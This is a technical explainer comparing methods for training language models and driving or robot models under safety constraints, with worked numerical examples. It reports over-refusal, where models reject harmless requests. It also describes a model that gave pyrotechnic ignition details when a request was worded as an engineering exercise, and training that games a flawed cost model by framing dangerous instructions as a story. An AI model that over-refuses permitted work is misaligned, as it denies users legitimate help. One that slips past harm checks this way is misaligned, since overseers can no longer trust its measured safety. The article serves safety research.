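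This improvement came from the whole process, including the new data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the multiplier, according to GPT-4. But they tested nothing between 1 and 2, and they used the fixed weights only in weighted sums. The fixed hinge penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* later outperformed the multiplier.

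### Later multiplier methods

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text. Annotators looked at different parts of an image and disagreed about what was safe, so the new dataset grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. Training was highly unstable, and when it stalled, the researchers often could not tell whether the data, the settings or the constrained method was at fault. They added a bound on the cost budget to stabilize training. They report gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

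Other successors simplify the training. Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce these to two by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs ranked pairs of responses but no separate reward model. Ordinary DPO would need pairs ranked by r − λc, and annotators rank responses only by helpfulness or by harm. Du and colleagues solve this by rearranging the formula for the best policy:

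c(x, y) = [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] / λ + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The difference in reward can come from a model already trained for helpfulness with ordinary DPO. The probabilities of the model being trained then imply a difference in cost, which training fits to the harm rankings.

Suppose β is 1, λ is 2, and response A is more helpful but more harmful than response B. Helpfulness training multiplied the original odds of A over B by 2.7, which implies a reward difference of 1. If the new model multiplies the original odds by 0.05, whose logarithm is −3, the implied cost difference is (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. The new model then predicts that annotators would rank A as more harmful 88% of the time. If they do so more often than that, training lowers the odds of A further.

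The full algorithm alternates between this training and a multiplier update. Du and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the reward shortfall and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors that depend on the data. The guarantee applies to a model picked at random from the run, and it assumes that the probability of each response to each prompt is a separate parameter. It also requires that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit, and a model that refuses harmful requests can meet this condition.

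But in most of their experiments they fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so those runs used an ordinary weighted sum. An adaptive version started from the model with λ = 2, brought back a separate cost model to update the multiplier, and improved on the fixed version in under an hour. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, both versions scored below the final model of Dai and colleagues, which needs more memory to train. Dai and colleagues had also trained the reward and cost models that produced these scores, so the scores may favour their model.

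*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) obtains a guarantee for the last policy, rather than only for an average or random one. To do this, it gives each harm its own multiplier and uses an optimistic update, like the one that damped oscillations for Moskovitz and colleagues.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a reward without a multiplier to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues developed it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) to replace refusal training, which teaches a model to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of a request. Small changes in wording can defeat that approach. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for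 the same facts.

Safe-completion training judges the response instead. The model first learns from examples to consult a written policy and then answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response is then scored from 0 to 1 on helpfulness (h) and on compliance with the policy (s), and the reward is the product h × s. A response can earn a high h without doing what the user asked if it offers useful alternatives or explains clearly why it declines.

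Here are three possible responses to a request that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, with illustrative scores.

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

With a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can outweigh any finite harm penalty. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores prevents this, because a response with a safety score of 0 earns a total reward of 0 however helpful it is. The bare refusal also earns little, which encourages the model to find the general explanation.

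However, the product sets no limit on harm. A borderline response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 scores 0.72, slightly more than the fully safe explanation. Similarly, a model with perfect helpfulness that commits a severe violation in 5% of its responses averages 0.95, more than the 0.9 of a model that is always safe but has a helpfulness of 0.9. By the test proposed earlier, the product therefore makes safety a strong preference rather than a requirement. An engineer who needs violations below 1% has to measure them separately and change the scores or the data if the rate is too high.

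To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Three to five people who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
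| Controlled comparison, safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model clearly more helpful without making it less safe. The share of responses that people rated as plainly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automated grader rated the two models about equally safe and the safe-completion model roughly half a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4.

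The grader also scored responses to about 9,000 prompts taken from ChatGPT use. Safety improved on ambiguous requests but fell slightly on openly malicious requests for illicit help. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point. Much of that rise may come from refusals that include safety information, which score 2 on the scale, while bare refusals score 1.

Yuan and colleagues compare their approach with the one in Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They say Anthropic trained the model to prefer responses that comply with policy and are more helpful, which balances the two aims without an explicit product.

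### Multipliers and group normalisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular way to train language models because it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to predict future reward. For each prompt, the model produces a group of responses. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

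Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) add cost limits to this method in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They found that it matters whether an engineer combines reward and cost and then normalises the result, or normalises each one separately and then combines them.

Suppose a driving model produces four drives for the same scene. The reward has a weight of 0.2 and leaving the road has a weight of 0.8.

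| Drive | Reward | Leaves the road | Advantage, combined first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | yes | −0.95 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | no | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | yes | −1.05 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | no | 0.95 | 0.6 |

When training combines the signals first, the reward has almost no effect, because its effective weight is 0.05 and the cost's is 1.0. Girgis and colleagues show that this in effect multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its own signal and divides it by the standard deviation of the combined signal. In this group, the yes-or-no cost varies five times as much as the reward.

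Now suppose all four drives leave the road. The cost no longer differs between them, so only the reward affects the advantages, and normalising the combined signal scales them up to 1, 1, −1 and −1. The reward's effective weight rises from 0.05 to 1, even though every drive is unsafe and the multiplier hasn't changed. With separate normalisation, the advantages are 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, so the reward keeps its weight of 0.2.

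Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise separately. They acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce the original Lagrangian exactly. A lone violation in a group of 16 gets a normalised cost of 3.9, while each violation in an evenly split group gets 1, so rare violations count for more. But the method makes the effect of raising a multiplier predictable.

Girgis and colleagues tested it on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark, with a model that takes camera images and outputs a four-second path. The constraints required at least 99% of drives to avoid causing a collision, at least 99% to stay on the drivable area and at least 99% to keep to the correct direction. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The benchmark's score multiplies such qualities by several safety checks, each worth 0 or 1, so one violation makes the whole score zero. For comparison, they also trained a model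 directly on that score.

| Method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Stays on drivable area, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
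| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

The constrained version with separate normalisation scored 0.774 on real scenes, compared with 0.612 for the model trained on the score itself. On synthetic scenes that start from a bad position, PPO with multipliers did slightly better, but it needs the additional network. None of the methods reached 99% on the drivable area, so none met the limit on the test scenes.

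The training logs match the numerical example. When Girgis and colleagues combined the signals first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight of the reward fell almost to zero. Even so, progress along the route kept increasing and compliance stayed below its target. When they normalised the signals separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps.

They also trained models to solve school mathematics problems in as few words as possible while meeting a minimum rate of correct answers. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 88.7% of the test problems correctly with separate normalisation and 73.1% when training combined the signals before normalising them. The required minimum was 95%, which the model met on the training data but not on the test.

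### Why a product helped in one case and failed in the other

OpenAI's reward and the driving score both multiply their factors, but the driving score's safety factors can only be 0 or 1. Breaking one rule makes the score zero, so a model that breaks two rules doesn't improve its score by correcting only one. OpenAI's safety score has intermediate values, so a response with a minor violation gets a higher reward than an equally helpful one with a serious violation.

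All-or-nothing scores are especially unhelpful in GRPO. If every drive in a group scores zero, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from those scores. If a model breaks a rule in 95% of its attempts at a hard scene, 44% of groups would contain only zeros with a group size of 16, which Girgis and colleagues used. If exactly one drive in a group scores above zero, it gets an advantage of 3.9 whether its score is 0.1 or 0.9, so training reinforces a barely acceptable drive as strongly as an excellent one.

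Group normalisation isn't the whole explanation, because PPO also did poorly with the all-or-nothing reward. It scored 0.589 on real scenes, compared with 0.737 for PPO with multipliers.

A language model can also be safe more easily than a driving model, because it can decline almost any request, while a car in traffic can't decline to drive. OpenAI's first training stage teaches the language model to decline helpfully before the product of rewards comes into use, so most groups should contain some responses with a positive reward. The driving model, by contrast, left the drivable area in about a fifth of the real scenes before reinforcement learning.

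The two studies also used different comparisons. Yuan and colleagues compared their product with refusal training but didn't test it against a multiplier with an explicit limit, so their results don't show that a product is better than a constraint.

### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it rejects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model that over-refuses is like a robot that stays so far inside its cost limit that it never reaches the goal.

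A tight limit does the most damage when the cost model is wrong about harmless responses. In the three-response example, suppose the cost model gives the safe explanation a cost of 0.5 instead of 0. Training then adjusts the multiplier to meet the same limit using the wrong scores.

| Limit on average cost | Refusals, correct cost model | Refusals, mistaken cost model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 83% |
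| 0.01 | 19% | 98% |

Tightening the limit tenfold hardly changes the number of refusals when harm is scored correctly, because the model can still give the safe explanation. Under the mistaken score, refusal is the only response with a harm score of zero, so a tighter limit rules out almost every other response.

Safety classifiers make enough errors in practice to affect training. Ji and colleagues tested classifiers on responses from their image-and-text dataset. Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision wrongly flagged 71% of the safe responses, and their own best classifier flagged 20%. If a harm limit allowed that classifier to flag at most 10% of similar responses, even a perfectly safe model would exceed it. Training could meet the limit only by teaching the model to avoid harmless content that the classifier tends to flag.

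*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 language models refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones. The share of harmless requests refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.7% and had almost no correlation with the share of harmful requests answered (r = −0.03), so the models that refused more harmless requests were not generally safer. This suggests that much over-refusal is avoidable. But the models also differ in their data and training methods, so the result doesn't show that a developer can tighten the harm limit on a particular model without making it refuse more harmless requests.

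Comparisons of training methods show a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models refuse noticeably too often after safety training. Models trained with SafeChain, an existing method, refused few harmless requests but had limited protection against harmful ones. Models trained with R2D, another existing method, refused most harmful requests but also many more harmless ones. The paper's own method achieved a better balance, though its models still refused some harmless requests.

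A limit on harm alone does not directly discourage false refusals. The helpfulness reward does, but a large multiplier on the harm limit can outweigh it. An engineer can add a second constraint on the refusal rate for harmless prompts, with its own multiplier. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, use this formulation to repair steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by shifting its internal activity as it runs. They minimise the loss of safety while allowing no increase in false refusals and limiting changes to the intended behaviour.

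For Qwen2.5-7B, the original steering vectors raised the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. The repaired vectors lowered it to 15.7%, with little effect on false refusals. The constraints are not guaranteed to hold exactly, but they nearly did in these tests. Training could use the same pair of constraints.

### When the cost model misses real harm

A cost model can also score harmful responses as safe. Training then lowers the measured cost by shifting the language model toward those responses, so the model appears to stay within the harm limit while still causing harm.

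Suppose the model in the three-response example can also present the dangerous instructions as a cautionary story. The starting model does this only 0.1% of the time. The story is as useful to the user as the plain instructions, with a reward of 2, but the cost model gives it a cost of 0. The measured limit is again 0.1.

| Strength of the KL term | Measured harmful responses | Actual harmful responses |
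|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10% | 10.7% |
| β = 0.2 | 10% | 39.7% |

With β = 1, the story stays rare because the starting model seldom wrote it. With β = 0.2, training can move the model further from its starting point and makes the story almost 300 times as common. The multiplier can't correct this because it responds only to the measured cost. A stronger KL term reduces the problem but also prevents some useful changes.

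The cost models in Safe RLHF were inaccurate enough to allow such errors. On test data, they correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round but only 84.5% in the second, when the researchers began adding prompts from their attacks. The cost models agreed with annotators about which of two responses was more harmful roughly three quarters of the time. Ji and colleagues' best classifier missed 13% of unsafe responses. Test accuracy may also overstate how well a cost model works in training, because training steers the language model toward responses the cost model gets wrong.

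Improving the cost model can help as much as improving the training method. In the experiment by Pandit and colleagues, replacing only the cost model improved safety slightly more than replacing only the multiplier with a hinge.

Dai and colleagues limited the damage by collecting labels on the newest model's responses in every round, so that each new cost model could learn from recent mistakes. They also had people judge the final responses, so their figure of 2.5% harmful responses is better evidence of safety than a low score from the cost model used in training.

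The same check is easier for robots, where a simulator can count real collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm inside a learned video model of the world, using Constrained GRPO with separate normalisation. A small network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each moment, and the cost of a movement is the average of its 16 highest predictions. The final test used a separate simulator instead of these predictions. There, the share of tasks the robot completed without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.
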